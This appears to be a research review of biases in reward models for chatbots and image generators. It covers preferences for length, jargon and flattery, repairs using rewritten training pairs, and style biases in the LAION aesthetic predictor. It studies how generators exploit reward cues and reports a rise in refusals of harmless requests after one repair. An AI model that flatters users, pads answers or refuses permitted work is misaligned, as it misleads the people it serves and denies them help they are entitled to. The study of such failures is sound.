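*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three LLM judges on five features of chatbot answers: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote its answers to magnify the feature. One jargon rewrite replaced a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure with the claim that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people then chose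 between the two versions of each answer, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

Two measures summarise the results for N pairs:

skew = (pairs in which the model prefers the magnified version) / N

miscalibration = (pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree) / N

Suppose a model prefers the magnified version in six pairs out of ten, and people prefer it in three. The model's skew is 60% and the human skew is 30%. Miscalibration can range from 30%, if the model's six pairs include the people's three, to 90%, if the two sets do not overlap.

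Averaged over the five features, the reward models had a skew of just over 60% and a miscalibration of 39.4%. A high skew does not prove a fault. Skew was highest for structure, with the reward models scoring the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred that version about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. People do seem to like lists in answers to questions. By contrast, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people only 33.7%. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

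For jargon, the reward models' skew was 47.5%, close to an even split, while the human skew was 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50%, which is more than the 49% disagreement expected from two judges choosing independently at those rates. The models' choices on jargon were therefore no use for predicting what readers wanted.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the strength of each feature with the choices made by people and by a reward model. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but that compares only the sizes of the correlations. The signs also differ, since people mildly disliked the features that the model favored.

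The jargon results suggest that such a preference comes from confounding in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Better-informed answers may contain more technical terms, so raters may have been rewarding the information rather than the jargon. When two versions of one answer differed mainly in jargon, most people chose the plain one. But the two datasets also had different raters and questions, which could also explain the different results.

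The vagueness result deserves less weight than the others. The questions used for it were about language-processing research, and the three people who judged those pairs were the researchers themselves, who knew what the experiment was testing.

### Why one rewrite misleads

A model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues pair a short answer that lists three benefits of exercise with a longer one that also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions a reduction in cortisol. The longer answer therefore also has more facts and more jargon.

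Language models also tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite, and Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) showed in *RATE* how much this can distort a measurement. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much an opening vowel affects a reward model's score. The effect should be close to zero. GPT-4o changed the openings as instructed but also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing those two scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, when the gain came from the corrected spelling.

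Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o took the corrected review and gave it back its opening vowel. This third version also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. In general, with R for the reward score, the effect for one text y is

R(add(remove(y))) − R(remove(y)), if y has the feature

R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y))), if y lacks it

where "add" and "remove" are rewrites by the language model. The RATE estimate is the average over all texts. The original text's score never enters the formula, so both sides of each comparison have been through the rewriting model and have had the same tidying. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

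Reber and colleagues proved that this average is correct under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and they must shift the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction meets the first condition. Changing the length probably does not, because a model tends to invent details when it lengthens a text and drop them when it shortens one. A RATE estimate for length can therefore still include the value of those details.

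A feature's average effect on the score can also differ between texts that have the feature and texts that don't, and Reber and colleagues give a formula for each average. In fiction, removing ornament from an ornate story might barely change its score, while adding ornament to a plain story raises that story's score.

RATE found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than a direct comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting, yet their reward models still scored the longer version higher nearly twice as often as people preferred it. The two studies used different reward models and measured different things. RATE measures the average change in score, and a model that adds only a small bonus for length will still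 be wrong wherever readers prefer the shorter text.

### Three kinds of training pair

To see how rewritten texts can repair a reward model, return to the invented forum where the longer story has 200 extra words and wins 70 pairs in 100. A rule that sees only length gives the longer story an advantage of ln(70/30), or 0.85 points. Researchers can add three kinds of pair to this data:

1. The cue goes into the losing text. A rewriter pads the losing story, and the original winner still wins.
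2. The cue changes and the label is a tie. One story appears with and without padding, and neither version wins.
3. Quality changes and the cue stays fixed. A rewriter makes a story better or worse at the same length, and the better version wins.

Adding 40 pairs of the first kind, each with the loser padded to be 200 words longer than the winner, brings the count to 70 to 70. The length advantage is then ln(70/70), which is zero. Adding 100 such pairs instead makes the count 70 to 130, and the rule penalises the longer story by 0.62 points. If the score rises in proportion to length, 20 pairs with a gap of 400 words cancel the advantage just as 40 pairs with a gap of 200 do.

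Ties work more gently. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use the loss

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when d is zero, and it has the same effect as half a win for each side. Adding 40 ties to the forum data makes the count 90 to 50, for an advantage of 0.59 points. Adding 400 makes it 270 to 230, for an advantage of 0.16. Ties shrink the advantage but can never turn it into a penalty.

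Training on pairs of the third kind doesn't change a scoring rule based only on length, because the rule gives both versions the same score. A network that takes the full text as input can lower its loss on these pairs only by learning what makes one version better, so the pairs help train it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on the first kind, using 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs for each feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement in miscalibration was in vagueness (down about 23 points) and jargon (down 17). For length, miscalibration fell by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise.

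For the other two features it went up, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With about 100 pairs per feature, these rises could be chance, but the training may also have caused them. Pairs of the first kind always put the cue on the losing side, so they train a model to penalize it even where people like it or don't mind it. Before the training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, and the training lowered both preferences.

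### Crome, DynaCF and RewardExplainer

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, combines the second and third kinds. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The rewrites can also change length or style, so these pairs only approximate the third kind. To make ties, Crome pairs two unchanged answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful for that question, so neither should win. These ties discourage the reward model from using surface differences, and nobody has to list those differences beforehand.

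The clearest evidence on length comes from 761 test pairs in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. A reward model trained on the original data was correct on 63.5% of these pairs, compared with 83.2% for one trained with Crome's pairs.

Ties made by paraphrasing were less useful than ties made by swapping the question. The quality pairs alone seem to have raised the score on RewardBench, a general benchmark, by 3.5 points over an earlier method called RRM. Adding question-swap ties increased the gain to 5.4 points, while adding paraphrase ties lowered it slightly to 3.3. Srivastava and colleagues write that every type of tie helped, but the paraphrase figure does not fit that claim.

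In June, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, took a different approach, which adds no pairs at all. Simple rules alter the surface of each winning answer, for example its formatting or stock phrases. While the reward model trains, the method repeatedly checks how much these edits change the winner's lead over the loser, and gives the pair a weight of

max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if an edit makes the loser score higher. A pair whose lead moves by 0.9 points or more counts for only a tenth of a normal pair. In the invented forum, giving each of the 70 pairs won by the longer story a weight of 3/7 would make the count 30 to 30.

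The effect of these checks on accuracy depends on their timing. On RM-Bench, another general benchmark, calculating the weights once, before training, lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that before training, a reward model has not yet learned the patterns it will rely on, so the weights are applied to the wrong pairs.

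Both methods need someone to choose the edits or the qualities. In *RewardExplainer* (September 2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to suggest which features a reward model responds to. To check a suggestion, they add the feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the first score rises and the second falls. On one reward model, 48.4% of their best version's suggestions passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. The features they found in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, included padding, polished wording and repetition of details from the user's question. They then added such features to losing answers and retrained the reward models on these pairs, which are of the first kind.

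| Method | Reward model | Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | RewardBench | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Crome | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | RewardBench | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | RM-Bench | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardExplainer | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 77.8 |
| RewardExplainer | RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 78.7 |
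| RewardExplainer | Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 78.0 |

Every row shows an improvement, but only part of it comes from the rewrites. When He and colleagues retrained each reward model on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs, the three models reached 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6%, accounting for 60% to 71% of the total gain. On the benchmark's style category, the part closest to creative writing, the rewritten pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three models. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general judgement, fell by about a point for RM-Mistral-7B and by less than half a point for the Skywork model.

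DynaCF's improvement is largest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to the right answer. The smaller model's accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is only the level of guessing. Its original score was below chance, as one would expect of a model that follows misleading cues.

### A story opening and a four-line poem

None of these five projects reports results for fiction or poetry. The nearest material is Reber and colleagues' film reviews. Xia and colleagues' training data for StoryReward did include machine rewrites of human stories, but those rewrites changed the ending or the tone and held no cue fixed. An invented story opening shows what controlled pairs might look like:

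> Nora locked the shop at six. Her brother's cap lay on the step, still wet, though it had not rained since his funeral.

Here are three rewrites, each meant to change one thing:

| Change | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| More words | Nora locked the shop at six, as she did every evening when the working day was over. Her brother's cap lay on the step outside the door, still wet to the touch, though it had not rained at all since the day of his funeral. |
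| Rarer words | Nora secured the emporium at six. Her sibling's cap reposed upon the step, still sodden, though it had not rained since his obsequies. |
| Weaker story | Nora locked the shop at six. Her brother's cap lay on the step, still wet, because it had rained heavily since his funeral. |

The original and the padded version would form a tie. The original and the weaker story, both 23 words long, would form a pair of the third kind. The original and a padded version of the weaker story, with the original as the winner, would form a pair of the first kind.

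The padded version has 45 words and describes the same events, but "cap" is now the 20th word instead of the 9th. The opening is slower, and Nora now comes across as a person of fixed habits. Many readers would prefer the original, so the tie label is wrong. Padding a chatbot's answer mostly wastes the reader's time, but changing a story's length always affects its pacing, which is part of how the story works. Readers would need to compare the two versions before anyone labelled them a tie.

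Word choice is part of a narrator's voice, so a rewrite can't make the vocabulary much rarer without changing the voice. A narrator who says "emporium" and "obsequies" sounds pompous, and the scene becomes comic.

The weaker story is the cleanest of the three because it removes the mystery by changing a few words, with almost no effect on length or vocabulary. But making it required knowing that the wet cap was the point of the passage.

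Double rewriting would help with some of this. Suppose a reward model gives the original 2.9 points and a rewrite with rarer words 3.1. Comparing the two puts the effect of rare words at 0.2 points. A language model then puts the rewrite back into plain words but loses the rhythm of the original, and the result scores 2.4. If the first rewrite had lost the rhythm too, the better estimate is 3.1 − 2.4, or 0.7 points, because the lost rhythm offset most of the preference for rare words in the first comparison.

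Crome swaps in a different question and labels the two answers a tie, which would be a poor choice for stories. An answer to the wrong question is useless, but a moving story written for the wrong prompt is still better written than a dull one. Labelling the two stories a tie would teach the reward model to ignore good prose.

Poems add metre and rhyme. Here is an invented one:

> The kettle sang, the embers spat,
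> The snow lay thick on field and stone;
> She set two cups, and there she sat
> To pour for both, and drink alone.

Replacing "alone" with the rarer "unaccompanied" lengthens the last line from 8 syllables to 11 and breaks the rhyme with "stone". Changing "and drink" to "imbibe" keeps the metre and the rhyme but makes the line sound like a joke. Adding a stanza to test length either delays the original last word or puts more text after it.

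Rhyme itself is easier to test. One way to remove it is to reverse the last line, giving "To drink alone, and pour for both". This keeps the words and the metre, but it gives away the poem's ending too early. Another way is to change the second line to "The snow lay thick on stone and field", which also keeps every word and the metre but doesn't affect the ending. A language model told to remove the rhyme and change nothing else might produce either version, but only the second is a fair test.

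With a few hundred pairs like the second one, researchers could compare how strongly a reward model and readers prefer rhyme. One rewrite would be enough, because a person can make such a swap without changing anything else.

### Reward bias substitution

Suppressing one cue can lead a generator to rely more on another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In the experiment described earlier, a length penalty made a chat model's answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

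The algebra in their proof shows how the pressure moves. Suppose that a reward is the sum of length, ornament and quality, and that each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among the stories a generator writes before training. After training with a KL penalty of weight β, average ornament has risen by

(1 + c₁ + c₂) / β

where c₁ is the correlation of ornament with length and c₂ its correlation with quality. If developers remove length from the reward, the rise becomes (1 + c₂)/β, which is a change of −c₁/β. So if the generator's longer stories tend to be plainer, with c₁ at −0.5, removing the reward for length makes its stories more ornate by 0.5/β standard deviations. Quality follows the same rule. If the generator's longer stories tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers average quality.

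These correlations depend on the generator, so the same repaired reward model can improve one generator and harm another. Fixed benchmarks do not show this because they do not include the generator.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published repairs on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. One repair adjusts scores for length after training. Across a set of chatbot prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for longer or shorter answers. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

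Of the 30 published repairs in their survey, five made outputs worse in at least one setting. Twelve improved outputs, but the studies of them did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The studies of the remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the repair's effect on output quality.

Their demonstration used a length penalty, not rewritten pairs, so it does not prove that rewritten pairs cause the same problem. The available results are encouraging. Srivastava and colleagues trained a chat model on preferences from their repaired reward model, and its win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. In another project that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, rewritten pairs aimed at length raised the same kind of win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and shortened the answers. Neither project reported how confident or sycophantic the trained model's answers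 were. Crome's repair increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points when the reward model chose among several answers.

Crome also partly avoids the objection because it trains on whatever qualities a prompt calls for instead of suppressing one chosen cue. Substitution is therefore less likely but still possible, since the language model that lists the qualities can leave some out.

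As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose a fuller version of the pressure test. Developers should optimise at least two different starting models on the repaired score, by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. They should also check whether the repair changed the overall scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β.

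For stories and poems, confidence and sycophancy matter less than features such as rare words, similes, rhyme and stock endings. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result covers only the features on the list. Someone also has to read the stories, because a list drawn up in advance would probably not have included "galactic", the word that came to dominate the stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment.

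## Subject and style preferences of the LAION aesthetic predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a model that scores how attractive an image is without reading a prompt. Christoph Schuhmann built it for LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for machine learning. Its scores helped to choose the training images for Stable Diffusion, an early and influential open image generator, and researchers still use the predictor in late 2026. It gives high scores disproportionately to a few subjects and styles.

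### A weighted sum of CLIP features

The predictor does not work on pixels directly. It takes the output of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, which describes each picture by a list of 768 numbers. The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows a small network with several layers, but the nonlinear steps between them are switched off. Without those steps, the layers amount to a single weighted sum. Schuhmann (2022) writes in *LAION-Aesthetics* that some networks with nonlinear steps predicted the ratings slightly better, but chose the linear model because the images it ranked highest looked more appealing.

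### Where the ratings came from

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the predictor's history through code, blog posts and an unlisted YouTube video that they found through LAION's chat server. The training data came from three sources:

| Source | Images | Mean ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 contest photographs | 210.1 | Users of the website dpchallenge.com |
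| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 AI-generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 logos and similar images | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

AVA supplies about 60% of the images but, by these figures, more than 99% of the votes. Training uses one average score per image, so a single volunteer's rating of a SAC image counts as much as the mean of 210 votes on a photograph. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of SAC's ratings. SAC's documentation warns that its raters were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably in the United States and Europe, with a taste for fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Nobody surveyed the raters, so this description is an inference. The claim that AVA's voters were mainly western is also an inference, based on the site's language and on who had internet access between 2002 and 2012.

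The ratings also do not all measure the same thing. The SAC and LAION-Logos volunteers rated each image on its own, but AVA's photographers voted in contests with set themes, such as skyscapes, so a 7 in one contest is not comparable with a 7 in another. AVA's makers found that photographs in contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to score lower, and that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs. *NIMA* (2017), which describes an earlier predictor, reports that the votes on about half of AVA's images have a standard deviation above 1.4. Averaging the votes discards that disagreement.

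LAION's founder, Schuhmann, chose both the model and the mix of datasets by personal judgement, and invited others to improve on them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reflects his taste alone. But its weights were fitted to other people's ratings, so his taste mainly affected the choice between candidate models.

### Filtering, evaluation and reward

LAION used the predictor to score 2.37 billion images that had English captions. About 600 million scored at least 5, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on them. Only 625,000, or one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use this smallest subset to fine-tune image generators. The predictor is still easy to apply to new collections. *image.classifiers.aesthetic*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's data-curation software, describes a ready-made version.

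Others use the score to evaluate generators. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) reports the average score of its images to check that adapting them to a user's taste has not made them worse. This check could mislead if the user likes abstract art, because a successful adaptation might lower the score.

A linear score is also easy to use as a reward, because its weights define a direction in CLIP's features, and moving an image in that direction raises the score. Before LAION's predictor existed, RiversHaveWings (2021) used weights fitted to AVA's ratings in this way to steer generated pictures of a witch and variants of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, counts the LAION predictor among the scorers that developers use for best-of-n sampling and for guiding training.

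### The Algorithmic Gaze audit

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections: the 1.2 billion images that LAION had kept using a score threshold of 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly western and modern art. They compared images scoring above 6.5 with those scoring below.

An analysis of captions in LAION's own collection used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how often a word occurs in captions of high-scoring images divided by how often it would occur there by chance. Captions that mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were over-represented among images scoring above 6.5, while those that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were under-represented. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 of the high-scoring images' captions, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in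 20 and "non-binary" in none.

Captions only partly show what the predictor responds to. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often don't mention when a person is white, which could explain why "Caucasian" is rarer than "Asian" above the threshold. Images captioned with the word "woman" may also tend to be posed portraits, which may score well because of their pose or lighting.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited one facial attribute at a time and found no clear pattern to which edits raised the LAION score. However, the five strongest correlations include positive ones for earrings and arched eyebrows and a negative one for moustaches, which is consistent with higher scores for women.

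For the two art collections, Taylor and colleagues had information about each work's origin, medium or style. The table gives a selection, with shares calculated from their counts:

| Group of images | Median score | Scoring 6 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Met: European paintings | 5.73 | 21.1 |
| Met: photographs | 5.40 | 8.2 |
| Met: Asian art | 4.93 | 4.1 |
| Met: European sculpture and decorative arts | 4.72 | 0.03 |
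| Met: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 |
| Met: Islamic art | 4.56 | 0.1 |
| Met: Greek and Roman art | 4.29 | 0.02 |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 5.97 | 46.7 |
| WikiArt: portraits | 5.90 | 39.8 |
| WikiArt: landscapes | 5.87 | 34.7 |
| WikiArt: nudes | 5.45 | 6.1 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 |

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They include 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", in which art is judged by white, western tastes. They warn that filtering by this score can remove whole traditions from image generators' training data.

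The filtering effect is real whatever its cause, but the figures fit a preference for pictures over objects at least as well as a preference for western art. Many of the low-scoring departments hold mainly objects, such as vases, masks and statues, and the predictor gives European objects low scores too. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. If the 6,191 works in that department had the same chance of reaching 6 as the European objects, we would expect about two to do so, and there would be about a 14% chance that none did. Greek and Roman art, the root of the western tradition, has the lowest median of any department. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may account for part of the pattern. Comparing paintings only with paintings, and statues only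 with statues, would show how much of the difference between cultures remains.

A few artists also account for much of the result. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the museum's 177 top-scoring images. In WikiArt, 376 of the 384 works by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted French city streets, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. If all the works by Cortès and Blanchard are labelled as cityscapes, they make up 70% of the cityscapes that scored at least 6.5. Without them, the share of cityscapes with such scores falls from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes.

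### Photorealism as an explanation

The predictor's scores fit a preference for recognisable scenes in familiar pictorial styles better than a preference for photorealism. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality, and connect this to the many photographs in its training data. The low scores of abstract art are consistent with their description. But Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork, have a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for Realist paintings. Woodblock prints, with their flat colours and outlines, also fit the description poorly, and the museum's photographs score lower than its European paintings.

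Xu interprets an experiment with 210 real photographs of faces as support for the photorealism account. Making the skin either lighter or darker lowered the LAION score slightly, by about 0.07 points on average. Making the same change outside the skin had a similar effect, so the predictor seems to penalise the alteration rather than a particular skin tone. This is evidence that the predictor responds to signs of editing, but not that it ranks photographs above paintings.

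The predictor's preference for images captioned with women is well documented, but a preference for clothed portraits could also produce it. Taylor and colleagues argue in their audit that the high scores for captions about women reproduce the "male gaze" of western art. Art historians have often made that criticism of the nude, yet only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or higher, which complicates the audit's interpretation.

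### How a linear model comes to score by style

CLIP learned from captions, and captions often name a picture's subject or medium, such as a sunset or an oil painting. Pictures of the same kind therefore tend to have similar CLIP features. Let m be the average feature list for a style, d the difference between one picture and that average, and w the predictor's weights. The score then splits into two parts:

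score = (w·m + b) + w·d

The part in brackets is the same for every picture in the style, so only w·d separates good pictures from bad ones within that style.

In an invented example, half the rated pictures are landscapes with an average rating of 6, and the other half are still lifes with an average of 5. Within each group, the ratings have a variance of 0.25. The gap between the groups adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. A model that gives every landscape a 6 and every still life a 5 has half the squared error of one that gives every picture the overall average, and its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. It would look like a fairly good judge of pictures, although it cannot tell which landscapes are better than others.

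The raters may have given still lifes lower scores without disliking them as a subject. Perhaps better photographers entered the landscape contests, or an early image generator produced the still lifes and drew them badly. Either would make style a useful cue in the training data, and the model would then apply that cue to all still lifes, regardless of who or what made them.

The predictor scores even styles that hardly anyone rated. The training data probably contain few carved masks, so a mask's score depends on weights learned from other images. A mask shown against a plain grey background may score like a dull product photograph.

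*Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) found that most collections of aesthetic ratings consist largely of attractive pictures with recognisable subjects. In the paper's own collection, which is more balanced and has little recognisable content, some relationships between visual features and beauty changed or reversed. A predictor trained on the usual collections can therefore learn relationships that hold only for the subjects people chose to photograph.

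### Comparing scores within and across styles

To find out how much a predictor relies on style, researchers could ask people to choose between pairs of pictures, with some pairs from the same style and others from different styles. The analysis has three steps:

1. For pairs from the same style, calculate how often the predictor agrees with the people. Accuracy near 50% means that it cannot judge pictures of that kind.
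2. For each combination of two styles, calculate how often people chose the first style and how often the predictor did.
3. Subtract the people's share from the predictor's. The difference is the extra advantage that the predictor gives to the first style.

Accuracy alone would not reveal this kind of bias, as a study of music shows. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined SongEval, a model that predicts how highly people will rate a song. Pop made up nearly half its training songs and had an average rating of 3.50, while jazz averaged 2.44. The model agreed with people more often on pairs of songs from different genres (71.3%) than on pairs from the same genre (66.9%). But it exaggerated their preference for pop over classical music, choosing pop 80.7% of the time, while people chose it 67.5% of the time.

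Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model to recognise pop. On one collection, a song's resemblance to pop had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its SongEval score. They then retrained SongEval to give more weight to songs it had scored badly and to keep its errors similar across genres. Accuracy rose to 70.3% within genres and 73.5% across them. This modest gain suggests the model had been relying on genre when better evidence was available.

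The pictures in the check should not all come from a generator. Xu found that the LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin among SDXL-generated faces. Picking the highest-scoring of four faces shifted the choice about one step darker on a six-step scale of skin tone. The shift disappeared with real photographs. Xu attributes the difference to the way SDXL renders faces, which would be easy to mistake for a preference about people.

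If the predictor can rank pictures by quality within a style, developers can filter each style separately. A threshold of 6.5 keeps 539 of WikiArt's 4,602 cityscapes and none of its 4,968 abstract paintings. Keeping the top 5% of each would leave 230 cityscapes and 248 abstract paintings. Selecting abstract paintings this way would be worthwhile only if the predictor had passed the first step of the check for abstract art.

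*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (Baidu's ERNIE Team, 2026) describes a partial version of this approach. The team sorted its training images into 10,000 categories and sampled the higher-scoring images in each one more often. But it also gave more weight to categories with higher scores overall, so any bias in the scores toward certain styles could still affect the mixture.

### Krea's case for opinionated ratings

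The company Krea tried to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds in its model FLUX.1 Krea, which it released on July 31, 2025, with a written account of the training (Krea, 2025). In passages quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), the Krea team reports that the LAION predictor strongly favours images of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. The team considers such scorers useful for removing bad images, but thinks that relying on them to select good ones passes these preferences on to the generator.

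Krea sells image generation, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the usual look as a fault. The audit's caption counts are consistent with Krea's claim about women, and blurred backgrounds are common in portrait photography, which AVA's contests would have included. Low resolution may explain the soft textures. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's account, notes that many scorers build on versions of CLIP that process images at only 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, smooth skin and skin with visible pores can look alike.

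Krea also objects to training on average preferences. It argues that if one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, merging their choices satisfies neither. As a hypothetical example, suppose each user chooses their favourite style over a pleasant, soft-focus portrait 60% of the time, but chooses the portrait over the other user's favourite 90% of the time. The portrait then beats fashion photography 65% of the time (the average of 40% and 90%), and beats minimalist drawings equally often. A reward model trained on both users' choices would rank the portrait first, although it is neither user's favourite.

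According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea's team had found that public preference datasets led to symmetrical, soft and bland images. Krea therefore hand-picked images that met its own aesthetic standards and collected preference labels from people who knew the model's weaknesses, using fewer than a million examples in all. This replaces the average taste with Krea's. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement by Krea's partner, praises the result for its photorealism, which is only one style among many.

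*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a later model from Krea. The company used quality scores only to drop extremely poor images, not to train the generator on more of the high-scoring ones. But the main reward in the last stage of training was still a Bradley–Terry model of general aesthetic appeal, so the generator could learn whatever cues that model had picked up.

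### Popular taste or the raters' taste

High scores for landscapes, street scenes and portraits may partly reflect a widespread taste. About 200 people voted on each photograph in AVA, so the votes are good evidence of what its photographers liked, but much weaker evidence of how people compare different kinds of picture. A voter who gave a sunset a high mark in a contest on skies was comparing it with other skies, not with a carved mask or an abstract painting. The SAC volunteers rated varied images on a single scale, but a few dozen enthusiasts gave most of the ratings.

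Baidu's team asked people with backgrounds in art, design and photography, many of them from Chinese institutions, to rank 1,000 images of many kinds. The LAION predictor also agreed poorly with this group, with a rank correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.74 for Baidu's own scorer. Baidu's scorer had an advantage because it had learned from ratings collected in a similar way. They also report that the LAION predictor overrates anime and casual snapshots. The team blames training data from AI-art communities, although most of the predictor's training data consists of contest photographs.

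These raters were specialists, who can differ from the public about pictures as they do about prose, so the predictor could still match popular taste despite the low correlation. Testing that would require asking a broad sample of people to choose between pictures, including pairs from different styles and traditions. If most people chose the street scene over the abstract painting, a higher average score for street scenes would accurately reflect popularity. It would still be a poor reason to discard every abstract painting from a generator's training data, because some users will ask for abstract paintings and want good ones.

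## Saturated colour, sharp detail and added people in reward-trained image generators

The LAION predictor has influenced image generators mainly through its use in selecting their training pictures. Image preference models have a more direct effect, because developers use their scores as the reward when training generators. This training exaggerates whatever raises the score, so comparing a generator's pictures before and after it can expose cues that a test on ordinary pictures would miss.

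### Four image preference models

Most of the experiments use one or more of four reward models. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) summarises how they were trained. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network that processes an image and its caption together. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, which encodes the two separately and compares the results. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a much larger model that can answer questions about pictures.

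| Reward model | Built on | Human judgements in training | Accuracy, four test sets (%) | Accuracy, MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 preference samples | 65.3 | 53.0 |
| PickScore | CLIP | users' choices among more than 500,000 generated images | 69.5 | 57.4 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.5 million pairs | 74.8 | 59.4 |

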